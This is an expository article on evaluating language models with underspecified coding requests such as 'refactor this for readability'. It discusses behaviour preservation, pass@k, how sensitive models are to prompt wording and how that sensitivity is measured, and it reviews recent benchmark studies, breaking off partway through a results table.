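# Evaluating language models on underspecified coding tasks such as refactoring for readability

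## What makes a coding task underspecified

A coding task is underspecified when several materially different results satisfy the request equally well. Researchers mostly evaluate language models' coding ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming problems with tests that a program either passes or fails. This method works when the problem states what the program has to do, but many requests don't. For an underspecified task, passing the tests is only partial evidence that the model did what the person wanted.

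Take this Python function, with the request "refactor this for readability":

```python
def f(a):
    r = []
    for i in range(len(a)):
        if a[i] != None and a[i] > 0:
            r.append(a[i] * 1.2)
    return r
```

The function goes through a list by position, skips entries that are `None` (Python's marker for a missing value) or not above zero, multiplies the rest by 1.2 and returns the results. Given `[10, None, -5]`, it returns `[12.0]`. Most programmers would want to change something here, but the request leaves a good deal open:

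- Whether `f` may get a new name. The present name is useless to a reader, but if the function becomes `apply_markup`, every other piece of code that calls `f` breaks until someone updates it.
- Whether 1.2 becomes a named constant. The name would have to state what 1.2 is, and nothing in the code settles whether it is a sales tax, a markup or a safety margin. A wrong name is arguably worse than a bare number.
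- Whether the requester wants comments, or type hints (annotations for the kind of value that goes in and comes out).
- Whether a list comprehension, Python's compact form for building a list, is clearer than the loop. It probably is for someone who writes Python daily, and less so for a reader who comes from another language.
- How much else may change, in this function and in the rest of the file.

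The example is realistic. *From Restructuring to Stabilization* (Peitek, Hess and Apel, 2026) used "Refactor this code for improved readability" as the general prompt of a large experiment, and cites earlier work in which programmers often asked models for refactoring in generic terms. The paper describes readability as subjective and dependent on context, including a programmer's experience and familiarity with conventions. A style guide resolves only some of this ambiguity. Python's style guide, PEP 8, ranks consistency within a project above consistency with the guide, and warns programmers not to break backwards compatibility just to comply. To follow this advice, the editor needs to know what the rest of the project looks like and what code calls `f`, and the request includes neither.

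*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the information a task can lack into goals, context and constraints, where constraints include permitted actions and what must stay unchanged. The request about `f` is missing information of all three kinds. The goal is vague because the intended reader isn't specified, the context leaves out the function's callers, and any limits on editing the rest of the file are unstated.

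### Why "the same behaviour" does not settle it

The word "refactor" ought to remove some of this freedom. *Definition Of Refactoring* (Fowler, 2004) defines refactoring as a change to the internal structure of software that makes it easier to understand and modify "without changing its observable behavior". *On Preserving the Behavior in Software Refactoring* (AlOmar, Mkaouer and colleagues, 2021) traces this last condition, called behaviour preservation, to the computer scientist William Opdyke, who required that the same inputs give the same outputs before and after the change. Developers usually check this by running the same tests on the old and new code.

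When refactoring for readability, many Python programmers would first replace `!= None` with `is not None`, a simple edit that can nevertheless change what the program does. PEP 8 recommends the replacement, and the rule *none-comparison (E711)* in Astral's linter, a program that flags questionable code, enforces it. CodeQL's *Testing equality to None* also recommends it, partly because other programmers find `is` easier to read.

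The `!=` operator runs whatever comparison the object's class defines, while `is not` checks only whether two expressions refer to the same object. Wang's *Using identity operators* explains that a programmer can customise `!=` but not `is not`. Suppose a shop's software passes `f` some objects for cancelled orders, which compare equal to `None` but still hold a price. The original code drops them because `!= None` is false. The edited code returns them because they pass the `is not None` check and their price is above zero. Real libraries redefine comparison too. Astral's *type-comparison (E721)* names NumPy, Pandas and SQLAlchemy as cases where switching from `==` to `is` or `is not` changes behaviour. Astral's *true-false-comparison (E712)*, the companion rule for comparisons with `True` and `False`, marks its automatic fix as unsafe for the same reason.

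The right result for the cancelled orders depends on what `f` is meant to do. In the Python-ideas thread *Programming recommendations (PEP 8) and boolean values*, a contributor discussed a similar function, which tested its argument with `== None`, and pointed out that a caller may have a good reason to pass an object that compares equal to `None`. The function was documented to react only to `None`, so the bug was in the function. On that reasoning, the edit to `f` is a bug fix, which is useful but is not refactoring in Fowler's sense. If the shop relies on `f` to drop cancelled orders, however, the same edit introduces a bug, and a reader can't tell from the code alone which case applies.

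Other tidy-looking edits carry similar risks. A comprehension that iterates directly over `a` gives the same results for lists, but `f` also accepts a dictionary with the keys 0 and 1. For `{0: 10, 1: 20}`, the original looks up the values and returns `[12.0, 24.0]`, but the comprehension uses the keys and returns `[1.2]`. An editor who takes 1.2 to mean a 20 per cent tax might write `x + x * 0.2`, which changes the result for an input of 3 from 3.5999999999999996 to 3.6 because the two expressions round differently in floating-point arithmetic.

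Fowler's definition of refactoring requires that observable behaviour stay the same. The Code Whisperer's blog post *what is refactoring* notes that a determined reader can object that almost any non-trivial change risks altering some observable behaviour. Taken literally, the definition would rule out most useful edits. A workable version has to state whose observations count, and the person who wrote "refactor this" has not done so. That person may not even have meant the word strictly, since practitioners often use it "very loosely", as *Principles in Refactoring*, a chapter of Fowler's book, notes.

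### Specifications, unit tests and pass@k

`f` lacks a functional specification, which states what a program must do by saying which outputs or effects follow from which inputs. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) defines a functional specification as covering observable behaviour but not performance, resource use or coding style. A reasonable first attempt for `f` would be "Return 1.2 times each entry that is a number above zero, in the original order", but even a more detailed functional specification would not cover readability.

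A unit test checks one small piece of such a specification. It runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, for example `f([10, None, -5]) == [12.0]`. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the HumanEval benchmark of hand-written Python problems, counts a program as correct if it passes a set of unit tests. Because a model can produce a different program each time it receives the same prompt, the usual score is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. Taking only k samples gives a noisy estimate, so evaluators draw a larger number n, count the c programs that pass, and compute for each problem

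pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen programs fail. If 3 of 10 samples pass, pass@1 is 0.3 and pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

The formula does not depend on how readable the code is. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) lists readability, maintainability and stylistic consistency among the qualities that measures of functional correctness do not assess.

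### Ambiguous, incomplete and contradictory descriptions

A task description can fail to specify a program in different ways. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (Larbi, Bouyousfi et al., 2025) takes three of these ways from the literature on software requirements and rewrites benchmark problems to illustrate each. One of the original problems, from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, reads "Write a function to get the n smallest items from a dataset."

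An *ambiguous* description has more than one interpretation, where an interpretation is a reading definite enough to decide whether a given result satisfies it. For example, a request for a function "to select the smallest of a data group" could mean one item or several. An *incomplete* description leaves out what should happen for some possible input or situation. "Write a function to get items from a dataset" omits how many items and which ones. A *contradictory* description contains conflicting statements, such as a request to get the n smallest items "but return one item only". No program can satisfy both parts of that request when n is greater than one, so somebody has to drop one of them, and each choice gives a separate interpretation.

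The types of underspecification are not sharply separated. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) discusses a problem that asks for the maximum value in a list of integers, decimal numbers and strings. This could mean the largest integer, the largest number of any kind, or the string that comes last alphabetically. The paper classes the problem as ambiguous, but one could just as well call it incomplete, since it gives no rule for comparing a string with a number.

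Terminology also varies between papers. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks, uses "underspecification" only for requests that lack critical information and are unsolvable without it, and treats ambiguity as a separate problem. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for the practical reason that competing readings are visible in the request, while missing information is not. The wider sense, which Richter and Papadakis use for all three forms, suits refactoring better. A model can always produce a plausible rewrite of `f`, so the task is never unsolvable, but the missing facts about its callers still matter.

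Sometimes a task is underspecified because the person requesting it hasn't decided what they want. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) gives the invented example of a manager who asks a colleague to "look into" a client's account, rejects the written analysis that comes back, and can't say what would have been right. The manager couldn't have worded the request better without first deciding what they wanted. Requests for readability seem prone to this problem, because people often recognise the version they prefer only once they see it.

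### What tests can decide

How much a test suite can settle depends on which part of the request is unclear.

*The intended behaviour is unclear.* Tests can check whether a program follows an interpretation once someone has chosen it. In the mixed-list problem, the benchmark's tests accept only the largest integer, so a program that returns the largest number of any kind fails, although the description allows it. A failed test may therefore mean that the program is faulty or that it follows a reasonable reading the test's author did not share, and the pass rate counts both as errors. If every test uses a list of plain integers, programs written to different readings all pass and the disagreement stays hidden.

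*The behaviour is clear but the desired quality is not.* The request about `f` is most naturally read this way, with the existing code as the standard for behaviour. Tests can reject a rewrite that changes a result on the inputs they include, but they can't rank the rewrites that pass. A model that returns `f` unedited passes every test that the original passed. Tests can also rule out a style choice by accident. If they call the function as `f`, a rewrite that renames it fails, even if the requester wanted the new name and all the callers were easy to update.

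Some requests leave both the required behaviour and the standard for code quality unclear. For example, "clean this up and make it handle bad values properly" doesn't specify whether a negative number is a bad value or a refund, or whether the function should raise an error on a string or skip it. Tests can check the behaviour only after these questions are settled, and they still won't show whether the code is well written. The original request can also become unclear in both ways once someone asks about the cancelled orders.

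Judging the quality itself takes some other instrument, such as human ratings or a model that grades the code, each with its own weaknesses.

### Ambiguity and prompt sensitivity

Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's output, or its score, changes when someone rewords a request without changing its meaning, for example from "refactor this for readability" to "rewrite this so that it is easier to read". It differs from ambiguity, which is a property of the request rather than of how a model responds to its wording. The two are easy to confuse because both can lead to several different programs for what looks like one task.

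The notation of Richter and Papadakis helps here. They write I(d) for the set of programs that are feasible interpretations of a description d. The description is underspecified if I(d) has more than one member, and no model comes into that definition. A model enters as a probability distribution over programs, given the text. To study sensitivity one compares the distribution for d with the distribution for a rewording d′, where I(d) and I(d′) are the same set. (Repeated runs of a single prompt differ as well, so only a difference beyond that counts.)

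A request's ambiguity and a model's sensitivity to its wording can occur separately. "Return the numbers in ascending order" is clear enough for most purposes, but a model might still write a correct program for that sentence and a faulty one for a paraphrase. A model might also return identical code for every version of "refactor this for readability", even though the request is ambiguous. Consistent output is therefore poor evidence that a request was clear.

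The comparison is fair only if the rewording keeps the meaning. Larbi and colleagues separate surface edits, such as swapped synonyms or a changed word order, from defects that alter what a description requires. The rewording must also not add detail. One of Peitek and colleagues' prompts ends with "especially with respect to identifier naming". A model that renames more variables in response is following a narrower instruction, so the requester would hope for its output to differ from the output for the general prompt.

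A test of prompt sensitivity needs wordings that allow the same set of results, which is hard to ensure when the request is vague. Some programmers would take "clean this up" as permission to fix bugs but would not read "refactor this" that way, so the two prompts may not be equivalent even though they look like paraphrases. Whoever builds the test has to make this judgement for every pair of wordings, and mistakes are more likely when the original request is vaguer.

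## How sensitivity to wording is measured, and what pass rates miss

To measure prompt sensitivity, evaluators can word a request in two ways and compare either the programs a model writes or the rates at which those programs pass the same tests. Pass rates are easier to compare, since most coding benchmarks come with tests, but a new wording can change most of a model's programs without changing the pass rate. *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2024) notes that announcements of widely used models often contain no analysis of prompt sensitivity, although users would generally prefer the less sensitive of two models with similar scores.

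### What a pass rate can hide

Suppose a model receives two wordings of the request about `f`. Wording A is "refactor this for readability" and wording B is "rewrite this so that it is easier to read". The model's answers fall into three designs, all of which keep the name `f` and pass every test. The shares below are invented:

| Design | Wording A | Wording B |
|---|---|---|
| A tidied loop | 70% | 20% |
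| A list comprehension | 20% | 70% |
| A comprehension with 1.2 as a named constant | 10% | 10% |

The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares:

TV = ½ (|0.7 − 0.2| + |0.2 − 0.7| + |0.1 − 0.1|) = 0.5

The total variation distance between the distributions of programs produced by wordings A and B runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no program in common. A value of 0.5 means that half of the answers to wording A would have to change to produce the mix for wording B. If each wording is equally likely, someone who sees a single program can then correctly guess which wording produced it 75% of the time. If every program passes the tests, the difference in pass rates is 0, and someone who sees only the test result can do no better than chance.

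The pass-rate difference can never be larger than the total variation distance. An equivalent definition of total variation shows why. Take any set of programs, and find how much more likely one wording is than the other to produce a member of that set. Total variation is the largest gap that any set can give. The programs that pass the tests form one such set, T, so

|P_A(T) − P_B(T)| ≤ TV(P_A, P_B)

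where P_A and P_B are the distributions of programs for the two wordings. The same holds for any rule that sorts programs into groups. A shift from one group to another still shows, but a shift inside a group disappears, and "pass" is usually a very large group. A big difference in pass rates therefore proves that the programs differ. A difference of zero leaves open whether they differ slightly or completely.

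This loss doesn't matter to someone who needs a script to convert one file and will delete the script afterwards, provided that the tests cover the inputs in the file. That person wants only correct behaviour and would ignore the differences that a pass or fail result discards. The loss matters when somebody will read, review or maintain the code, which is presumably why anyone asks for readability.

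Averaging over problems can also hide the effects of wording, because a change that helps on one problem and hurts on another may leave the benchmark score unchanged. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis on text tasks rather than code, Sadrieh (2026) found that the interaction between phrasing and example accounted for 54% of the variability per example. A single phrasing was rarely the best or the worst for every example. Evaluators should therefore compare wordings problem by problem before averaging.

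Total variation is awkward to apply to real code, however. Two long programs are seldom identical character for character, so two batches from the same prompt may have no program in common and a measured distance of 1, the maximum. Even if an evaluator groups the programs by design, small samples can inflate the distance. If a model chooses between two designs with equal probability, and the evaluator draws five programs for each of two wordings, the measured distance will average about 0.25 even if the wording has no effect. Researchers who compare real programs mostly want a graded measure, and they need to know how large it is when the wording hasn't changed.

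### Comparing the programs themselves

The most direct attempt to do this for coding prompts comes from Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues (2026), in *Code Roulette*, published in April 2026. Their procedure takes one prompt at a time:

1. The model answers the unaltered prompt several times (five in the experiments). These programs are the reference samples.
2. A program alters a share r of the prompt, starting at r = 0 and rising in steps to r = 1.
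3. At each step the model writes another five programs.
4. A similarity measure compares every new program with every reference sample, which gives 25 comparisons per prompt and step.
5. The average of the comparisons is the result for that value of r.

Paleyes and colleagues alter prompts in three ways. Typos replace characters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard. Synonyms replace words with alternatives from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words by meaning. For paraphrases, Google's Gemini model rewrites the whole prompt, and they sort the results into low, medium and high alteration by how little text each shares with the original.

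The similarity measure is TSED (Tree Similarity of Edit Distance). A parser turns each program into a syntax tree, where a loop, for example, is a node and the statements inside it are its branches. The score depends on how many edits would turn one tree into the other, and ranges from 0 for completely different programs to 1 for identical ones. Paleyes and colleagues also tried measures designed for ordinary text, but these distinguished poorly between programs. One of them, BERT score, gave more than 91% similarity in all 26,532 comparisons.

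TSED does not measure correctness, and the inequality for total variation does not carry over to it. A tiny edit to the tree can turn a passing program into a failing one. Three possible edits to `f` show how far apart the two kinds of measurement can be:

| Edit to `f` | Effect on the pass rate | Effect on tree similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Loop becomes a comprehension | None, if the tests use lists | Large fall |
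| `> 0` becomes `>= 0` | Fails any test that includes a zero | Very small fall |
| `f` becomes `apply_markup` | Fails every test that calls `f` | Very small fall at most |

Paleyes and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They argue that structural differences matter even between equivalent programs because they affect code review, maintenance and trust. They recommend adding functional tests where correctness is critical.

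### Does open-endedness make models more sensitive?

The experiments used four models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. The first set of tasks was 20 older exercises from LeetCode, a website for programming practice. The second was 20 exercises that LeetCode published in March 2025, after the models' training data ended. Paleyes and colleagues wrote the third set, 22 open-ended tasks with no single correct answer, on subjects such as simulations, data science and games.

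Across all the tasks, typos reduced similarity the most. It fell quickly until about 60% of the characters had changed, then levelled off near 0.3, by which point the prompts were unreadable. Synonyms caused a sharp drop at the first step of 10% and a slow decline after that. Paraphrases followed much the same pattern. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the least sensitive to synonyms, and its similarity never fell below 0.6.

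Similarity was highest on the old LeetCode tasks at every level of prompt change. On the new ones, it fell below 0.5 only after more than half of the prompt had changed. On the open-ended tasks, it was about 0.7 with no change to the prompt and fell below 0.5 once 10% of the prompt had changed.

Models may be more sensitive to wording when a task is open-ended, since a request that permits many programs gives a small change in wording more ways to take effect. The experiment can't establish this, because the open-ended tasks were also probably unlike anything the models had met in training. Paleyes and colleagues explain the result mainly by this novelty. The new LeetCode tasks control for it only in part, because their text was new but they were still puzzles of a familiar type, with a familiar kind of solution.

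The old LeetCode tasks illustrate the opposite problem, contamination, where the test problems were in the training data. The models solved almost all of these tasks. A model that has memorised a solution needs only enough of the prompt to recognise the exercise, so it may write the same program even when much of the text is damaged. A robustness test on such tasks partly measures recognition, so low sensitivity is weak evidence of how the model would handle a request it had never seen.

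A cleaner experiment would use two versions of each new task, one open-ended and one with a full functional specification, and apply the same alterations to both. Paleyes and colleagues already have material for such a pair. Their main task set includes a calculator class with its operations listed, while the prompt in a smaller appendix experiment is only "Write code to make a calculator". In that experiment, which had a different purpose, a model rewrote the request as four people with different backgrounds might, and could add any details each person would consider relevant. ChatGPT produced a web application for an experienced engineer's version and a couple of classes with tests for a junior engineer's. The result is believable, but it is not evidence of prompt sensitivity in the strict sense, because the prompts no longer described the same task.

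The automatic alterations raise a milder form of the same doubt. WordNet lists "twine" as a synonym of "string", but a programmer would not write a request to reverse a twine. A rate of 10% is also not always a small change. If each character has a 10% chance of a typo, nearly half of all six-letter words will contain at least one. The measured distance could come partly from damage to the request and partly from models' sensitivity to harmless variation. The paraphrases are closer to what users do, and for those Paleyes and colleagues used an automatic measure to check that the meaning stayed similar.

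### Subtracting the noise floor

The similarity of 0.7 for unaltered open-ended prompts means that programs the same model wrote for the same prompt were an average distance of 0.3 apart. That distance is the noise floor of the task set. The programs differed even though the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, was 0. At that setting, a model chooses the most likely next piece of text at every point, but in practice its output can still vary between runs. Over all the tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini had a similarity of about 0.9 for unaltered prompts, and the other two models were less consistent.

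A fixed similarity threshold such as 0.5 is easier to reach on some task sets than on others. On the open-ended tasks, similarity had to fall by 0.2 to reach 0.5. If the new LeetCode tasks started at 0.9, their similarity had to fall by 0.4. Some of the contrast between "10% of the prompt" and "more than 50%" comes from these different starting points.

One way to correct for this is to subtract the noise floor. The formula below is a suggestion made here and is not part of Paleyes and colleagues' method, although it has the same form as a statistic known as the energy distance. Let D(A, B) be the average distance between a program written for wording A and one written for wording B. Let D(A, A) and D(B, B) be the average distances between separate programs written for the same wording. Then

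excess distance = D(A, B) − ½ [D(A, A) + D(B, B)]

For the three designs of `f`, the distance between two programs is 1 if their designs differ and 0 otherwise. Two programs for wording A differ with probability 1 − (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.46, as do two programs for wording B. A program for A and a program for B differ with probability 1 − (0.14 + 0.14 + 0.01) = 0.71, so the excess is 0.71 − 0.46 = 0.25. Without the correction, an evaluator would report a distance of 0.71, even though two identical wordings would have produced 0.46.

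Subtracting only D(A, A) from D(A, B) is not enough when rewording changes how varied the programs are. The procedure in *Code Roulette* already measures D(A, A) at r = 0. Suppose wording A produces a loop half the time and a comprehension half the time, while wording B always produces a loop. Then D(A, B) and D(A, A) are both 0.5, so the simple subtraction gives 0 even though the wording has an effect. The full formula also uses D(B, B), which is 0, and gives an excess of 0.25.

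For Paleyes and colleagues' open-ended tasks, the published figures allow only the simple subtraction. At an alteration rate of 10%, the distance is just over 0.5, and subtracting the floor of 0.3 leaves an excess of a little over 0.2. That is still a noticeable effect for such a modest rate, but it is less than half of the raw distance. Anyone who uses the correction should also estimate its uncertainty by resampling whole tasks. Each step in *Code Roulette* has about 3,400 comparisons, but they come from 62 tasks and reuse the same programs many times, so they hold much less information than 3,400 independent comparisons would.

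The correction does not show whether the remaining difference is harmful. If a model answers wording A with a clear loop and wording B with an equally clear comprehension, the excess distance is large, but the user may be happy with both. The same difference is a nuisance for a team that wants its code to look uniform.

### Newer models and right-or-wrong scores

*Code Roulette* tested models that their developers have since replaced. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, along with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It mostly uses multiple-choice questions. Romanou and colleagues altered the questions with typos, extra spaces, split words, surrounding quotation marks, added personas, paraphrases and other changes meant to preserve the correct answer. They recorded whether each model answered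 each version correctly.

Their main measure splits the variation in these right-or-wrong results into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The variance between questions arises because some are harder than others, whatever the wording. The variance within a question arises when the model gets some versions right and others wrong. The brittleness score is the within-question variance divided by the total variance. Suppose a model answers two questions with four versions each, and gets every version of one right and half the versions of the other. Its overall accuracy is 75% and the total variance is 0.1875. The within-question variance is 0.125, so the brittleness score is two thirds. Because the score is a proportion, a model that is right nearly everywhere can still have a high one if its few errors depend on the version.

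For most of the open-weight models, about half of the variance lay within questions. The share was lower for the two commercial models but still above a quarter. The effect depended heavily on the type of change. The most damaging word-level change reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average accuracy from 78.6% to 72.2% and GPT-5's from 74.0% to 64.7%. The worst of three kinds of paraphrase lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and by 5.7 for GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. These worst cases were chosen after the fact, so chance makes the drops look somewhat larger. Romanou and colleagues also ran each version only once. They point out that random variation between runs therefore counts as brittleness, which makes their figure an upper bound on the effect of the wording.

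The large score drops in *Brittlebench*'s coding results have little to do with rewording an instruction. Romanou and colleagues ran two open-weight models, Qwen-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, on HumanEval. Word-level changes reduced Qwen-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models had copied the damaged text into their programs, writing lines such as `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`, which Python can't run. HumanEval's prompts are themselves Python code, a function header with a description, so splitting a word can break a name that the program needs. Human and automatic checks of whether the alterations preserved meaning covered six benchmarks, apparently the multiple-choice ones. The HumanEval results also include no paraphrases, which are the changes most like a second user asking for the same thing. *Brittlebench* thus shows that newer models remain sensitive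 to noisy text in multiple-choice tests, but leaves mostly open how sensitive they are to the wording of coding instructions.

Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that right-or-wrong scoring may understate sensitivity because it misses changes from one wrong answer to another. On a multiple-choice test, these are the only changes it misses, since each question has one right answer. On coding tasks, it also misses changes from one correct answer to another, which should make up most of the variation for a request such as "refactor this for readability".

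### When the scoring exaggerates sensitivity

Scores can also err in the other direction. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six question-answering and mathematics benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They first scored the answers by the usual mechanical rules, such as matching the text of the answer or comparing the probabilities the model gives to the options. Then they had another language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

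The difference was very large for some models. On a set of science questions, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small open-weight model, ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the mechanical rules, with a standard deviation of 0.28, compared with 0.005 under the model judge. Using the model judge also made rankings more stable across templates, raising the average correlation between rankings of four open-weight models from 0.30 to 0.92. Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from the scoring, which rejected correct answers in an unexpected form.

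The inequality above, under which a score can't exaggerate the difference between complete outputs, still holds here because the outputs did differ between templates, if only in format. The scores exaggerated the difference in what the outputs meant. The same can happen with code. Suppose wordings A and B both lead to correct rewrites of `f`, but 10% of the programs for A and 60% of those for B rename the function. If the tests call `f`, the pass rates are 90% and 40%, a gap of 50 points between programs that all compute the same thing. An evaluator who looked only at the scores would think that wording B made the model worse at programming.

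It is uncertain how often this happens in coding benchmarks, because Hua and colleagues tested none. Their result for mathematics suggests that well-built tests are less affected. The checker for that benchmark simplifies expressions and tests whether they are equivalent, and it produced rankings about as stable as the model judge did (0.959 against 0.965). A unit test is more like this checker than like text matching, because it runs the program and ignores how the code is written. Scoring can still go wrong outside the test itself, for example when the evaluation software fails to extract the code from a chatty reply or requires a particular function name. *Brittlebench* may have a related weakness. It accepts only an answer letter inside a prescribed marker, so some of the measured drops could be formatting failures.

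Hua and colleagues' human ratings also qualify their conclusion. For each benchmark, people judged one model's answers under all 12 templates. Across the six benchmarks, correctness was the same under every template for 73% of the sampled questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, this was true of only 52%, even though average accuracy hardly changed between templates. Sadrieh similarly found considerable sensitivity on individual problems despite a stable average.

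### Rewording instructions to coding agents

Two papers from August and September 2026 reword instructions for coding agents, which are models that can search a codebase, run commands and edit files over many steps. Both use SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects. Tests check whether the agent has fixed each problem. One paper also uses SWE-bench Pro, a related but harder benchmark.

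In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite formal problem reports in the casual style people use with coding agents, keeping code, error messages and other technical content unchanged. They tested four models on 192 bug fixes and 189 feature requests, three times per condition. For bug fixes, the change in the share of solved tasks ranged from −1.6 to +0.9 percentage points and averaged zero. For feature requests, it ranged from −3.9 to +0.7 and averaged −1.8. None of the eight comparisons was statistically significant. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on the reworded bug reports had a standard deviation of 3.3 points between runs, about twice the fall attributed to style.

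In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), one model reworded and reordered each problem report, another checked that nothing essential was missing, and an engineer reviewed the result. The share of tasks solved in a single run did not change for GPT 5.1 or GPT-5.4-mini. For DeepSeek-v4-Flash, it fell from 72.8% to 70.8%, while the average number of actions rose 33%, from 46.2 to 61.5. The new wording changed how the agent worked far more than how often it succeeded, and the extra actions made it more expensive to run.

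The evidence suggests that a change in the style of a prompt has little effect on current agents' pass rates, at least on detailed problem reports. We can infer much less about the code they write, because neither set of results includes a measure of how much the patches (the edits that an agent submits) differ. If two wordings led to quite different designs and both passed, the change in wording would count as having no effect.

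Contamination complicates even the finding about pass rates. Chen and colleagues gave models the identifier of a SWE-bench Verified task and pieces of its description, without the code. Each model showed clear signs of having seen the task before for more than 65% of the tasks, and could recall details of the actual fix or its tests for more than 18%. A model that remembers a task may not depend much on how the report is worded. Consistent with this, changing the code's familiar appearance lowered pass rates more than changing the report did. When Chen and colleagues replaced the names of files, classes and functions in the agent's view of the project, the three models' pass rates fell by 6.0 to 7.4 percentage points.

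Memory probably isn't the whole explanation for the small effect of wording. Kim and colleagues' models did worse when bug reports omitted the desired behaviour, so they were using the text to some extent. Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks that were newer than the model. It solved 19 of them (17.3%), and the same number when Chen and colleagues reworded the reports, replaced the names and rearranged the code all at once. This is weak evidence that agents can tolerate new wording on unfamiliar problems, because 19 solved tasks are too few to reveal a loss of two or three percentage points.

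## What benchmark tasks supply that real requests leave out

The agents in those last experiments worked from detailed problem reports, which may be why rewording had so little effect. A benchmark task usually states the same requirement several times in different forms, so if one sentence is vague, a model can find what it omits elsewhere in the prompt. People rarely give coding agents this much detail in their own requests.

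### How a prompt repeats a requirement

If `f` were a benchmark problem, its prompt might look like this:

```python
def apply_markup(prices: list[float | None]) -> list[float]:
    """Return each price with 20% added, leaving out missing
    prices and prices that are not above zero.

    >>> apply_markup([10, None, -5])
    [12.0]
    """
```

If someone deletes everything after the comma in the docstring (the description at the top of the function), the remaining sentence gives no rule for missing or negative prices. But the type hints in the signature (the line with the function's name, inputs and output) still show that the input can contain `None` and the output can't. The example also still shows a missing price and a negative price being removed, so only the treatment of zero becomes uncertain.

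A single example in a prompt can supply requirements that are missing from the instructions. One task in LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems, asks for the smallest possible sum of n "distinct positive" integers in which no two different elements add up to k. If the words "distinct positive" are deleted, there is no smallest sum, because negative numbers can make it arbitrarily low. But the prompt also gives the answer for n = 2 and k = 6, which is 3. If the list could repeat a number, 1 + 1 would give 2, and if it could contain zero, 0 + 1 would give 1. A reader can therefore infer both deleted words from the example.

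In the request to refactor `f`, the existing code specifies the behaviour in more detail than a docstring would, but nothing in the code repeats or clarifies "for readability".

### Removing detail from benchmark prompts

The k-avoiding list comes from an experiment by Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*. They compared HumanEval, whose 164 problems have a signature and a short docstring, with 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems. The LiveCodeBench prompts contain a full description, a list of constraints, the input and output formats, and several worked examples. A model altered each prompt in three ways:

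- *Lexical vagueness* replaces precise words with broader ones and makes the names of functions and variables less informative. "Sort" becomes "arrange", and `intersperse` becomes `place_between`.
- *Under-specification* deletes one explicit constraint, such as a limit on a value or a rule about order.
- *Syntax and formatting* changes add typos, broken punctuation and irregular spacing.

The tests stayed the same. Ten models, from small open-weight ones to GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote one program for each prompt at temperature 0. The average changes in pass@1, in percentage points, were:

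| Alteration | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical vagueness | −7.1 | −0.2 |
| Deleted constraint | −11.8 | −0.9 |
| Formatting noise | −1.5 | −0.4 |

Size gave no consistent protection. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each lost 9.7 points on HumanEval when a constraint was missing.

Akli and colleagues attribute the smaller drop on LiveCodeBench to the repetition in its prompts. The difference also comes partly from difficulty. The models solved about 73% of the original HumanEval problems and only 24% of the LiveCodeBench ones, so scores had less room to fall on LiveCodeBench. Relative to those scores, deleting a constraint lowered the solve rate by 16% on HumanEval and about 4% on LiveCodeBench, which is still a large difference.

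The deletions may also have been more damaging on HumanEval. One of them changed "between every two consecutive elements" to "into the input list", which removes the main requirement of the task. On LiveCodeBench, a deletion could remove a limit such as 1 ≤ C ≤ 10⁹, which specifies how large the inputs get but rarely affects the right answer. Deleting the same requirement from two copies of a prompt, one with its examples and one without, would isolate the effect of repetition.

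The names in a signature also give the model information. Akli and colleagues separately tested Claude Sonnet 4 on HumanEval with reworded docstrings but the original function names, and it scored 96.3%, slightly above its original 95.7%. When they also changed the names, it scored 89.0%. The researchers suggest that a familiar name helps a model retrieve a memorised solution. However, HumanEval's tests call functions by name, so part of the drop could be a scoring error if the evaluation software did not handle every new name.

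Larbi and colleagues tested models on the ambiguous, incomplete and contradictory rewrites described earlier, and reported large drops in performance for every model and every type of defect. Akli and colleagues, who all worked on that paper too, now argue that such results from short prompts overestimate how fragile models are when a prompt combines descriptions, constraints and examples.

### Adding detail

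Zi, Menon and Guha (2025), in *More Than a Score*, varied the level of detail directly with a method called PartialOrderEval. For each problem, GPT-4.1 wrote a very detailed prompt from the original prompt and its reference solution (the correct program that comes with the benchmark). Zi and colleagues then shortened this prompt in several ways, for example by asking a model for summaries of 10 to 200 words. With the two extremes, this gave 41 prompts per problem. They used HumanEval and ParEval, a benchmark of scientific programming. The table shows pass@1 for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an older open-weight model, with ParEval's results for OpenMP, a system for running C++ code on several processor cores at once:

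| Prompt | HumanEval | ParEval (OpenMP) |
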